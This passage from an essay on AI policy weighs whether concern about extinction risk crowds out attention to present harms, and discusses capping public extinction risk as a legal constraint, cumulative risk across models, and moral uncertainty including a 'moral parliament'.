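In the survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another.

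The experiments could not show whether legislators and foundations neglect present harms. Researchers could study this using Coxon's resignation, which suddenly increased attention to extinction. They could compare committee hearings, staff time and grants before and after September 2026, using another field of technology policy to control for the effects of the election.

Anyone asking whether present harms are being crowded out would have to decide what counts as crowding out. Suppose a committee held 10 hearings on AI in one year, 8 of them about present harms, and 30 the next year, 12 of them about present harms. The share falls from 80% to 40%, but the number rises by half. A campaigner against biased hiring software has lost something only if there would otherwise have been more than 12 such hearings. Newsweek describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to "kill switches", so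 Congress has not dropped present harms, but it has not passed those bills.

### Combining the approaches

One compromise is to treat rights as constraints and maximise expected value among the options that respect them. For example, a law could forbid companies from exposing the public to more than a 1% chance of extinction without the legislature's approval, but leave them free to weigh harms and benefits within that limit.

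Whether the industry exceeds the limit depends on which estimate is used. It is far above the limit on Hubinger's estimate and below it on the superforecasters'. A government could borrow from the rules for deep uncertainty and apply the limit to the highest credible estimate, but someone would have to decide which estimates are credible.

A limit on each decision is also easy to evade. If every new model carries a 0.5% chance of extinction, each one can fall within the limit, but the chance that at least one of 20 models causes extinction is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, if the risks are independent. The law would therefore need a limit on the total risk and a way to divide it among competing companies.

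The constraint might also rule out every option. If a foreign rival is going to build a dangerous system anyway, the public may face a risk above 1% whether domestic companies race, slow down or stop. A government could apply the constraint only to the risks that its own companies create, even if the total risk might be higher as a result. Or it could minimise the total risk, but then it would be comparing outcomes instead of applying a constraint.

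Some philosophers suggest treating the choice between moral theories as a further kind of uncertainty. Suppose an official has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which carrying on is 10 units better than slowing down, and a credence of 0.2 in a theory on which carrying on is 50 units worse. The expected value of carrying on is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the official should slow down. But nobody knows how to compare the two theories' units. If the second theory's units are worth half as much, the result is +3 and the official should carry on.

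Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Delegates who disagree about nearly everything could still trade votes and agree on outside evaluators. Their bargain over the pace of development would depend on what happens if they fail to agree. At present, the companies would continue development, so delegates who want a slowdown would have to offer more to get it.
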